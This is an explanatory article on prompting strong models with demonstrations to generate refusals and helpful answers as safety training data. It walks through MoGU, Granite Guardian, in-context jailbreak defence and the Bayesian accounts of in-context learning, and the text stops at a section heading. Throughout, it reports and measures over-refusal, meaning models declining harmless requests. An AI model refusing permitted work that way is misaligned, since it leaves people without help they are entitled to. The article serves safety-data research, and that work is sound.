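# Few-shot prompting of strong models to generate refusals and helpful answers as training data

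## Why developers generate refusals and helpful answers on purpose

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and refuse some. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give what the user asked for, and a helpful answer is one in which the model provides it, even if it shouldn't have. A harmless request is one the model should answer, and a harmful request is one its developer wants it to refuse. To train a model to make this distinction, developers need examples of the right behaviour. They often also need examples of the wrong behaviour, which are refusals of harmless requests and helpful answers to harmful ones.

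Few-shot prompting is one way to generate refusals and helpful answers. A developer writes a few worked examples into the prompt of a capable model (the strong model), adds a new request, and lets the model continue the pattern. The developer uses the output as training data, usually for a different model.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It rarely refuses anything. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, an automated judge rated 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe. The other 61% were not all refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko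 and Schlag (2026) describe refusal in base models as near zero, and on some of their tests more than half of a base model's replies could not be scored.

Supervised fine-tuning changes this. It is further training of a model to reproduce given responses to given requests. For a request x and a target response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

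where π is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the target text becomes more probable. The formula is the same for a refusal as for a recipe, so a model learns to refuse harmful requests simply because the dataset pairs them with refusals. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a share of about 5% refusals was often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests. For OLMo 3 the share was of the same order: *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of its training data, in which two safety datasets supply about 60,000 of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. After that stage, the unsafe rate that Latif and colleagues measured for the ordinary chat version had dropped from 39.0% to 3.0%.

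The helpful answers in the training data matter as much as the refusals. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two within thirty. When the researchers mixed in helpful answers, the best configurations refused about 90–93% of harmful requests, though they still refused 14–23% of harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to overly cautious safety training.

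The next stage of training works on comparisons. A preference pair is two responses to one request, one of them marked better, either by people or by a model acting as judge. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs themselves. If y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ the worse one and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

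Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The formula uses both responses, so the loss can't be computed without a worse one.

The alternative is to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide another model's training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a reward model that takes a conversation and two candidate responses, analyzes their strengths and weaknesses, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the two on a six-point scale. Reinforcement learning then makes the other model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

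These later stages do not automatically strengthen refusal. In OLMo 3, DPO raised the unsafe rate, and the finished chat model's rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9%, slightly higher than after fine-tuning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% in the finished model. Latif and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### Four combinations of request and response

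Two kinds of request and two kinds of response make four combinations.

| | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Desired; a safety-trained model writes it readily | Undesired (over-refusal); rare for everyday requests |
| **Harmful request** | Undesired; rare | Desired; a safety-trained model writes it readily |

In *MoGU*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave each of 300 harmless and 300 harmful requests both a helpful answer and a refusal. For the desired responses, which are helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, they mostly kept what the model under study produced when simply asked. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the model's own responses for these two cases, and removes the few that are of the wrong type with a keyword filter.

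Sampling from a fine-tuned model does not reliably produce the undesired responses, which are unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found this when they tried to build preference pairs from a model's own output. They sampled three answers to every harmful request and kept a pair if the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Most harmful requests yielded no pair, because the model never complied. For one model, Apertus-8B, they got 5,088 pairs for harmful requests and 53,184 for harmless ones. The harmless count was that high only because the researchers used a system instruction to force a refusal whenever the model had not refused on its own. They had no such fallback for harmful requests, and chose not to use harmful answers from another model. Commercial models have also become less likely to comply with harmful requests.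 In 2026 OpenAI described its older standard tests of disallowed requests as "relatively saturated" and reported results on harder ones.

Models rarely refuse harmless requests, but they do so more often when the request looks like a harmful one. Neuwinger and colleagues wrote harmless requests by replacing the dangerous terms in harmful requests and keeping the framing. On one such set, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 45.1% of the requests, Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0%, and Gemma-4-31B refused 7.5%. These figures may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Still, over-refusal persists in recent commercial models. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related test cases, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. A developer can therefore collect natural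 over-refusals on requests that resemble harmful ones, but will find almost none on topics like cooking and holiday plans.

The table is also cruder than what models write. When Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, 44 responses to harmful requests were not effective refusals, but only 25 of these were harmful. Of the other 19, nine mixed refusal with leakage, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. Some developers now deliberately train models to give responses between refusal and full compliance. The response policy in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) allows a model to offer a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the benign part of a request. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions and reported that it was substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The four cells are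 still useful for making data because a developer has to specify what kind of response to generate.

### What the undesired responses are for

If a user asks how to make lentil soup for four people, a helpful answer lists the ingredients and steps, while a refusal apologises and says the model cannot assist with cooking. Developers don't want a product that refuses this request, but the refusal has three uses.

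Developers can generate a refusal to serve as the worse response in a preference pair. If the request is for a soup recipe, the recipe is the better response and an apology is the worse one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes building the safety data for NVIDIA's reward model this way. For harmless requests, the better response was an ordinary answer that had passed a safety classifier, and the worse one was an over-refusal made with a prompt template. For harmful requests, the better response was safe and the worse one was unsafe. Each kind of pair corrects for the other. A reward model trained only on pairs where the refusal wins could learn that apologetic wording earns a high score, and pairs like the soup example counter that. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same safety blend to train a later NVIDIA model.

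Developers can use the generated responses as labelled examples to train a refusal classifier, a model that judges whether a response is a refusal. The apology about soup enters the training set with the label "refusal", and the recipe with the label "not a refusal". The off-diagonal cells (refusals of harmless requests and helpful answers to harmful ones) matter because if every refusal in the training set concerns weapons or fraud and every helpful answer concerns soup or homework, a classifier can score perfectly from the topic alone. Neuwinger and colleagues addressed a similar problem in fine-tuning. Almost all the short, direct requests in their safety data were paired with refusals, so they added 25,103 short harmless requests with answers.

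Text generated on purpose as a refusal or a helpful answer also comes with a presumptive label, which is useful because refusals can be hard to label. Zbib and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether a response was a refusal in only 89.0% of 300 cases. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations rather than on its text, with refusals of harmful requests as the positive examples. The classifier predicted refusal with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. OpenAI also used deliberately bad synthetic responses for its rule-based rewards, which score responses against written rules.

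**Training data for a one-sided model.** Du and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on refusals of harmless requests until it tended to refuse everything. GPT-4 wrote these refusals from a worked example. They fine-tuned a second copy on helpful answers to harmful requests, so that it tended to answer everything. The loss for the refusing copy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the refusal divided by the loss on the helpful answer. For the soup request, this loss falls as the apology becomes more probable and the recipe less probable.

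Neither copy is useful alone. A small added network, the router, processes each request and sets how much each copy contributes to the first five tokens of the response, and the original model generates the rest. In one test set, the share of harmful requests that did not get a recognisably safe response fell from 33.5% to 0.5% with Vicuna, an open chat model. Refusal phrases did not become more common in responses to harmless requests. With Falcon, another model, the share on the same test fell only from 23.5% to 17.5%.

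### Demonstrations, instructions and fine-tuning

Suppose a prompt contains the request "Describe a bicycle" with the response "Two wheels, no engine, wet when it rains", then "Describe an umbrella" with "One handle, eight ribs, lost by Tuesday", and finally "Describe a kettle" with no response. A capable model will probably answer with three short phrases about a kettle, the last of them a small complaint. Each request paired with a response is a demonstration, an example in the prompt for the model to imitate. When a model adapts to such examples, this is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

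An instruction alone is often enough to generate refusals, and Neuwinger and colleagues generated their forced refusals this way. Demonstrations help when the developer cares about the form of the answer, which is easier to show than to describe. *Refuse without Refusal* splits refusals into a statement of refusal and a rationale for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to over-refusal in models trained on it. A developer who wants refusals that give a reason without a stock apology can write three examples and prompt the strong model with them to generate more in the same form.

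Unlike in-context learning, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the behaviour remains when the prompt is gone. Developers use in-context learning to create the data, for example by prompting the strong model to refuse a soup request. They then use fine-tuning or preference training on that data to move the other model towards the behaviour or away from it.

### Why a model writes the data

People could write all of these refusals and answers, and have written some of them. The helpful answers to harmful requests in Du and colleagues' dataset came from an existing collection that people had annotated by hand. But it is hard to get enough examples this way. Neuwinger and colleagues call recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work costly and slow. They say human testers provide the highest quality but rarely cover less common languages at scale. Their fine-tuning set contains about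 409,000 safety examples in 44 languages, roughly half refusals and half answers. One model wrote the responses and another checked them. At five minutes a response, one person would need about seventeen years of full-time work to write as many.

There is a similar gap in scale between model and human ratings. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives the sizes of four open preference datasets. Models rated two of them, which hold 61,000 and 270,000 pairs, and people rated the other two, which hold 7,000 and 22,000.

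Variety is a less certain advantage. One model with one prompt tends to repeat itself, and a classifier or reward model can learn to rely on a stock phrase. Developers can add variety by using several models. NVIDIA generated candidate responses with five open models and picked one better and one worse response at random for each request. Changing the demonstrations between batches also adds variety and takes almost no extra effort.

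A strong model may be harder to use than a paid writer because it has usually had safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues list the generator's refusals among the main obstacles to producing synthetic safety data, since much of the content is harmful by design. This affects one of the two undesired cells more than the other. A strong model can refuse a harmless request about lentil soup without writing anything it has learned to withhold, but its training suppresses helpful answers to harmful requests.

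## Prompting a strong model to refuse harmless requests

A strong model answers nearly every everyday request, so a developer who wants it to refuse one has to give it an instruction, an example, or both. Du and colleagues used both to make the data for MoGU, their system that mixes a refusing copy and an answering copy of one model. They published their prompts and the rest of the procedure, so MoGU is a convenient case to follow.

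### Building the MoGU dataset

The 300 harmless requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 general instructions, and the 300 harmful ones from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The researchers kept the other 220 AdvBench requests for testing. A helpful answer and a refusal for each request (a "glad" and a "rejection" response, in their terms) make 1,200 responses, which came from several places:

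| | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | The model under study; GPT-4 where that model refused | GPT-4, all 300 |
| **Harmful request** | Existing answers in AdvBench | The model under study; GPT-4 where that model answered |

For the two desired cells, the researchers first prompted the model they were going to train. They searched its responses for ten stock phrases, such as "I apologize" and "I can't assist", and threw out any refusals of harmless requests and any answers to harmful ones. GPT-4 then wrote replacements.

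Du and colleagues don't report how many replacements GPT-4 wrote, but their test results allow a rough estimate. Before any extra training, Llama 2 used a refusal phrase in 14% of its responses to 800 other harmless requests and refused all 220 AdvBench test requests. If it behaved the same way on the training requests, GPT-4 replaced about 42 of its helpful answers and none of its refusals. Falcon used refusal phrases in only 3% of its responses to harmless requests but failed to refuse 56% of the AdvBench test requests, so GPT-4 would have written about 170 of its 300 refusals of harmful requests. Including the 300 over-refusals, GPT-4 would have written roughly 340 of the 1,200 responses for Llama 2 and 480 for Falcon. A model with less safety training therefore has more refusals in GPT-4's style.

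### The prompt, with one request worked through

The prompt for refusing harmless requests is a few lines long. It starts with an instruction to follow the demonstration below and write a "rejection response" to a "benign instruction". The demonstration has a request labeled "Benign Instruction" and a refusal labeled "Rejection Response". The request is to name the five members of the UN Security Council, and the refusal begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot name the five members". The new request follows under a second "Benign Instruction" label, and the prompt ends with the label "Rejection Response". Because the prompt has a single demonstration, this is strictly one-shot prompting. A few-shot version would include more demonstrations before the new request.

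Suppose the new request is "How should I store fresh basil?" A script inserts it into the slot in the prompt and sends the whole prompt to GPT-4. The prompt ends at the point where the apology begins in the demonstration. The instruction and the final label both indicate that a refusal should come next, and the demonstration shows what form it should take. GPT-4 might write "I'm sorry, but I cannot tell you how to store fresh basil." The script saves that sentence as the refusal of the basil request, then repeats the process for the next request, using the same demonstration.

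The Security Council question works well as an example because it isn't sensitive. If the demonstration had refused a question about knives, GPT-4 might have tried to give a safety reason for every refusal, which would be hard for a request about basil. The label "benign" probably also helps, because it makes clear that the refusal is deliberate.

Du and colleagues used the same question in the prompt for helpful answers, but replaced the word "rejection" with "glad" and began the response with "Sure, the five permanent members of the United Nations". (The Security Council has fifteen members, so the helpful version also corrects the question.) For refusals of harmful requests, they used a different demonstration, a request for an article promoting drug use. That refusal begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against", which introduces a reason and doesn't name the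 task. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ in wording as well as in what they refuse, so a model trained to tell over-refusals from justified refusals could learn the wording and ignore the requests.

### What changed in MoGUv2

The follow-up, *MoGUv2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), relies less on the strong model. It again collects 300 harmless and 300 harmful requests, but GPT-4o writes only the refusals of harmless requests, still prompted with demonstrations. The model under study writes the helpful answers to harmless requests and the refusals of harmful ones, and the answers to harmful requests again come from AdvBench.

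This method is simpler, but it may not produce enough refusals. The researchers discard responses of the wrong type and, according to their appendix, no longer have a strong model replace them. This hardly matters for Llama 2, but Falcon still failed to refuse 56% of the AdvBench test requests. On the same reasoning as before, it would supply only about 130 of the 300 refusals of harmful requests. Training the answering copy requires both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmful request, and Du and colleagues don't explain whether they sampled again or trained on fewer requests. The appendix also lists AdvBench as the source of the harmless requests, which must be a mistake, since AdvBench contains only harmful ones. The source given in the main text is Alpaca.

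They also keep only the first sentence of each response so that training takes less compute. For the basil request, the helpful answer might shrink to "Stand the stems in a glass of water", while the refusal stays whole because it was already one sentence. If a refusal gives a reason or offers other help after its first sentence, that part is cut. A developer who plans to shorten responses this way needs to get only the first sentence of the demonstration right.

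Reasoning models write out their thinking before the final response, so a refusal can go in either part. It can follow empty reasoning, or the reasoning itself can begin with "I'm sorry". The researchers trained small DeepSeek R1 models on both forms, and putting the refusal inside the reasoning improved safety more. Moving the refusal there needs no new demonstration, since a script can place the same sentence in either position.

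The choice of harmless requests also mattered. When the researchers added the system to models already fine-tuned for a reasoning task, they took half of the 300 harmless requests from that task. Without those requests, accuracy on the task fell by 1.77 points for one model and 5 points for the other.

Neither MoGU paper tests the prompt without its demonstration, so we don't know whether the instruction alone would have produced the same 300 refusals. Their ablation experiments cover the loss terms and the architecture. Neither paper reports how often GPT-4 or GPT-4o failed to refuse.

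The first paper offers indirect evidence from a rival defence, in which Du and colleagues put demonstrations of safe behaviour into the prompts of the models under test, without training them. The share of harmless requests that Llama 2 answered with refusal phrases rose from 14% to 92%. Falcon's share rose from 3% to 17%, and Vicuna's fell from 3.6% to 2.1%. MoGUv2 reports similar figures for all three. The same method can therefore make one model refuse almost every harmless request and barely change another. GPT-4 is much stronger than these models and was also explicitly told to refuse, so it probably complied far more reliably, though this is a guess.

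### Refusals without a demonstration

Both the MoGU prompt and the refusal templates that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano are fixed texts with a slot for the request. NVIDIA doesn't say whether its templates contain demonstrations. The two methods differ more clearly in the variety of their output, because NVIDIA used several templates and several models, while Du and colleagues used one of each for MoGU.

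Adding a single sentence to a harmless request can also prompt a model to refuse it. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) built IBM's models for detecting risky requests and responses. For training data, they needed varied responses to harmless requests that look harmful. They sent each request to three models in three versions: unchanged, with a sentence asking the model to comply, and with the sentence "This request is nuanced and potentially harmful, so please refuse."

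That sentence is easy to write, but it is false for these requests. A model that accepts it will probably justify its refusal by claiming the request is harmful. This is realistic, because many real over-refusals come from misreading a harmless request that way, but it would make little sense for a request about basil. The Security Council demonstration works for any request, however innocent, but it yields flat refusals that few deployed models would give.

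Refusals can also come from a fixed list instead of a strong model. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) added a one-bit switch to a small Llama model that determines whether the model answers or refuses. They took 9,000 requests from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Each request went into the training data twice, once with its answer and the switch set to answer, and once with a refusal and the switch set to refuse. They drew each refusal at random from a list of twelve sentences they had made, such as "I must decline this request". For example, a question about the benefits of data visualization tools was paired with "This is something I cannot assist with."

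Each of the twelve sentences appears 750 times on average, and none mentions what the user wanted. But every one is certain to be a refusal, so nobody has to check them.

The stock refusals were enough for this purpose. Feng and colleagues tested the model on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful requests. The model refused all 450 when the switch was set to refuse. When the switch was set to answer, it answered 95.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 94.8% for the original model. When the model had to set the switch itself, it answered only about 32% of the harmless requests. But that was a failure to classify the requests, and the model had learned classification in an earlier stage, from requests without responses. The experiment covers one model with a billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

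### What a demonstration adds, and what it costs

A refusal modelled on the Security Council example mentions the subject of the request, in this case basil, while a stock refusal uses only "this" or "that". Whether this difference matters depends on how the developer uses the data.

A refusal classifier trained on helpful answers and stock refusals can score well just by checking whether the response shares words with the request, because every answer to the basil question mentions basil and no refusal does. It would then misclassify a real refusal such as "I can't give advice on storing basil" as a helpful answer. Training on refusals that name the request removes this shortcut. A reward model trained on preference pairs could learn the same shortcut and give a high score to any response that repeats the user's words.

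Naming the request matters much less in MoGU itself, because the refusing copy affects only the first five tokens of a response, little more than "I'm sorry, but". It probably helps that the refusals all open the same way, and a fixed demonstration is good at producing that consistency.

A demonstration also fixes the form of the refusal, which the sentence that Padhi and colleagues added leaves to the model.

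The drawback is that the model copies the example's wording. Three hundred refusals based on one example are likely to share their first five or six words, although neither MoGU paper measures this. Some repetition would occur even without an example, because models have stock refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by type and includes 144 from GPT-4o that gave no reason. Of these, 72% were identical, and the core wording was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models also each had a dominant sentence, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons.

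By that standard, drawing at random from twelve sentences produces fairly varied refusals, since each sentence makes up only about 8% of them. A single demonstration replaces the model's stock opening with the developer's, so it adds no variety. None of these papers tests drawing at random from a dozen demonstrations with different openings, which would make the refusals vary while still naming the request.

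### Demonstrations for writing the requests

Real over-refusals mostly concern harmless requests that look harmful, so a developer who wants to reduce them needs many such requests. A strong model can also write these from examples. The examples are usually requests without responses, and the model continues with more requests of the same kind.

Padhi and colleagues took their examples from XSTest, which sorts its harmless requests into ten categories. These include homonyms (such as a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program), figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. In the prompt, the researchers explain why the developer wants such requests and give a sample question about how to smash a ball in tennis, noting that "smash" only sounds alarming. They then give one category's name, description and some examples, and ask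 for five new requests. They ran the prompt for all ten categories on two Mixtral models, which makes 100 requests for each full pass.

The prompts for plainly harmful requests gave a topic and a description but no examples. The difference makes sense because it is much harder to describe what makes a harmless request look harmful than to name a harmful topic. However, if the training requests borrow from the XSTest test set and follow its categories, a good score on XSTest is weaker evidence of how a model will treat unfamiliar requests.

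*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much examples help. The researchers needed small requests that Claude Opus 5 would decline at least some of the time, each asking for a hedged negative verdict on a real entity. After GPT-5.6 wrote the candidates, they sent each one to Opus four times and had two other models judge the responses. A candidate was usable if the judges agreed on at least three responses and both called at least one of them a refusal.

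Only 10.0% of the candidates were usable when the prompt contained a written specification of the kind of request. The researchers then replaced the specification with two lists, one of requests that Opus had declined and one of requests that it had always answered, and told GPT-5.6 to work out what distinguished them. The share rose to 70.0%. Some of that gain may come from better information, since the specification described what the researchers thought Opus would decline, while the lists recorded what it had actually done. A developer could put the same information into a description, but would first have to work out the pattern instead of leaving that to the model.

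Increasing variety again lowered the usable share, which dropped to 22.8% when the researchers gave every call its own combination of entity and allegation. Examples seem to work best for requests similar to them. Opus may also have been willing to answer many of the assigned combinations, in which case no prompt could have raised the share much.

Mixing the output of several models is a gentler way to get variety. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gave GPT-4 and Gemini example requests in each of five categories that models usually refuse, including copyright infringement and explicit sexual content, and combined their outputs into sets of 100 requests per category. These requests were meant to be refused, but the procedure would be the same for harmless ones.

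The most elaborate recent version puts the examples inside a loop. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, start from 1,200 harmless requests in an existing dataset and have Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite them to look riskier. The prompt groups its examples by type:

- a request with a decent or neutral aim but a questionable method;
- alarming wording for a harmless act, such as cleaning up a spilled drink in a bar without anyone noticing;
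- a vague request with both a lawful and an unlawful reading, such as tracking a son's social media accounts.

A safety classifier then checks the rewritten request. If the classifier doesn't flag it, Gemini has to make it look more harmful. If the classifier does flag it, Gemini uses a second prompt to judge whether the request is actually harmful. The prompt shows where the threshold lies with three labelled examples, two acceptable requests and one that goes too far. If Gemini judges the request harmful, it goes back for revision with the reason attached. Once a request passes, Gemini uses a third prompt to write a response that helps with the harmless part and is careful with the rest.

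The loop has two weak points. A classifier's flag differs from a chat model's refusal, so some of the requests may never have caused an over-refusal. The judge also has instructions to accept ambiguous requests unless they contain directly harmful content, so "harmless" is a loose label here. Neuwinger and colleagues had a similar problem with the labels on their rewritten requests.

Even so, the requests were useful. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on 1,200 safety examples, and it refused 12.0% of the harmless requests in their validation set. Adding 1,200 examples from the loop lowered that rate to 1.4%, while the rate of unsafe responses rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. The validation requests had gone through the same loop, so this result overstates the improvement. On XSTest, a more independent check, the model trained on the final set of 2,400 examples still refused 34.8%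 of harmless requests, compared with 56.4% for one trained on 2,400 examples drawn at random from a larger safety dataset.

These examples teach a model how to respond to difficult harmless requests, so they contain the desired responses. A developer who also needs undesired responses, for preference pairs or a refusal classifier, can use a prompt like MoGU's to generate refusals of the same requests. The refusals would then be of requests that models do sometimes refuse.

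## Why a few examples change whether a model refuses

The same few demonstrations can make one model refuse almost every harmless request and barely affect another model. Explanations of in-context learning differ on what a model takes from the examples: the task behind them, their form, or a compressed summary that steers the rest of the computation.

### Inferring the task behind the examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading, a hidden property the researchers call a concept.

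Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the prompt is unusual text. But a biography is still the best explanation for it, and biographies give the nationality next. In symbols,

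p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of what each possible concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. Adding more demonstrations shifts the weight onto a single concept.

Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes the best possible one if the demonstrations carry enough information. For demonstrations of k tokens each, the condition is

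Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

for every concept θ other than the true one, θ*. The sum runs over the k tokens, and each KL term measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token. The ε terms measure the confusion that comes from stringing unrelated examples together, at the start of each example and at the separator between them. Longer demonstrations add terms on the left, so by this account a refusal that gives a reason should identify its concept better than a bare "No".

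The researchers tested the theory on a small artificial dataset generated from known concepts. Models trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Removing the concepts from the training data made in-context learning much worse. In a result that went beyond the theory, larger models learned better in context even when they predicted the training data no better than smaller ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial data to large models in practical use.

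### The same inference with refusals

Suppose a model considers only two concepts. One is an ordinary assistant that answers harmless requests, and the other is an assistant that refuses everything. Bayes' rule says how a demonstration should change the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(demonstration | refuses everything) / P(demonstration | ordinary assistant)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, the odds of "refuses everything" start at 1 to 99, and the demonstration shows a refusal of a harmless request. If that refusal has a probability of 90% under "refuses everything" and 5% under "ordinary assistant", the likelihood ratio is 18.

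| Refusals shown | Odds of "refuses everything" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by the same amount, but the second one changes the probability most. A model with lower starting odds needs more examples. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, three refusals raise the probability to only 37%, and a fourth raises it to 91%.

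The likelihood ratio also depends on which request the demonstration refuses. If the request is harmful, an ordinary safety-trained assistant might refuse it 90% of the time too. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 99 no matter how many such refusals the prompt contains. Seeing harmful requests refused would therefore teach a model that reasoned this way nothing about how to treat harmless ones.

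### Three models, one set of refusals

In-context defence (ICD) tests that prediction. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed placing one or two refusals of harmful requests before every conversation so that the model refuses such requests more reliably. They expected no increase in over-refusal. As evidence, they reported that three models' average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell only from 62.0 to 60.2 with two demonstrations.

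Du and colleagues tested this rival defence alongside MoGU and counted refusals directly. The table compares its effect on their 800 harmless requests with its effect on the AdvBench test requests.

| Model | Harmless requests met with a refusal phrase | Harmful requests without a recognisably safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.00% → 92.25% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Falcon 7B | 3.13% → 16.88% | 55.91% → 1.82% |
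| Vicuna 7B | 3.63% → 2.13% | 5.50% → 4.09% |

Falcon comes closest to the prediction. It learned to refuse nearly all of the harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless ones rose only moderately. Llama 2 already refused these harmful requests, and the demonstrations made it refuse almost all of the harmless ones too. Vicuna hardly changed. It answered 12 fewer of the 800 harmless requests, which could be chance, though its failure rate on a second set of 200 harmful requests fell from 33.5% to 23.0%.

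The phrase list used for the harmless column includes expressions as general as "Sorry" and "I do not", so it must have counted some genuine answers as refusals. Those errors can't explain the Llama 2 result, because GPT-4's ratings of the same model's helpfulness also fell, from 3.84 to 1.84 on a five-point scale. Llama 2's GLUE score didn't reflect the problem and rose slightly with two demonstrations, from 56.3 to 57.2. Most GLUE tasks involve choosing between fixed labels, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a model can still do this while refusing ordinary requests for help.

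Llama 2's higher starting rate of refusal phrases could explain only part of the difference between the models. Without ICD, it already used them about four times as often as the other two. ICD then multiplied Llama 2's odds of using a refusal phrase by about 73, Falcon's by about 6, and Vicuna's by about 0.6, so the same demonstrations must have affected Llama 2 much more. If Falcon's odds had grown as much as Llama 2's, it would have refused about 70% of harmless requests instead of 17%.

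The two-concept calculation doesn't explain why they should. Llama 2 may have drawn a conclusion about the user. An ICD prompt opens with a user asking for something harmful, and a cautious assistant might reasonably become wary of whatever that person asks next. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Wei and colleagues' own theory doesn't cover the problem either. They treat a model as a mixture, λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, of a harmful and a safe way of responding. If each demonstration favours the safe component by a log-likelihood ratio of at least Δ, then

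k ≥ (1/Δ) [ ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε ]

demonstrations bring the model's risk within ε of the safe component's. With a likelihood ratio of 18, λ at 1% and ε at 0.05, the bound comes to 1.3, so two demonstrations are enough. That agrees with how few ICD needs. However, the proof assumes that the new request is harmful, so it says nothing about what two refusals do to a question about basil.

### Copying the form rather than the rule

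Llama 2's behaviour makes more sense if models learn the form of the examples more readily than the rule that connects requests to responses. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this in classification and multiple-choice tasks. The researchers gave models 16 demonstrations, each an input with its label, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance fell by at most 5 percentage points for nearly every model, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. It should have fallen much further if the models were learning the rule from the examples. The tests covered six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and used each in two ways.

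Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Showing only inputs or only labels was about as useful as showing no demonstrations. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what inputs look like, which outputs are possible, and how the two are formatted together, and that the model learned the rule linking inputs to outputs in training.

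An ICD prompt shows harmful requests, all answered with refusals. A model that learns the range of possible responses from it, but little about which requests they belong to, will treat refusal as the only possible response. This fits Llama 2 well. It doesn't fit Falcon, which learned most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or Vicuna, which learned little of anything.

The claim about labels was also too broad. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), by a second group of researchers, repeated the tests on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changed. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points if every label was wrong. Averages over many datasets had hidden how much the slope varied, from slightly below zero to 0.815. It tended to be small where the model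 could barely do the task.

The slope was steepest for a dataset for detecting hate speech. That task resembles judging whether a request is harmful, so a model may well be able to learn from examples which requests to refuse. But it would need examples of both requests to refuse and requests to answer, and ICD includes only one kind.

Neither study involved free text. Min and colleagues guess that correct outputs may be unnecessary for free text too, but leave the question open. Testing this is difficult because the researcher has to make a response wrong for its request but still typical of responses in general. A refusal of a harmless request comes close to meeting both conditions.

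### One vector for the whole task

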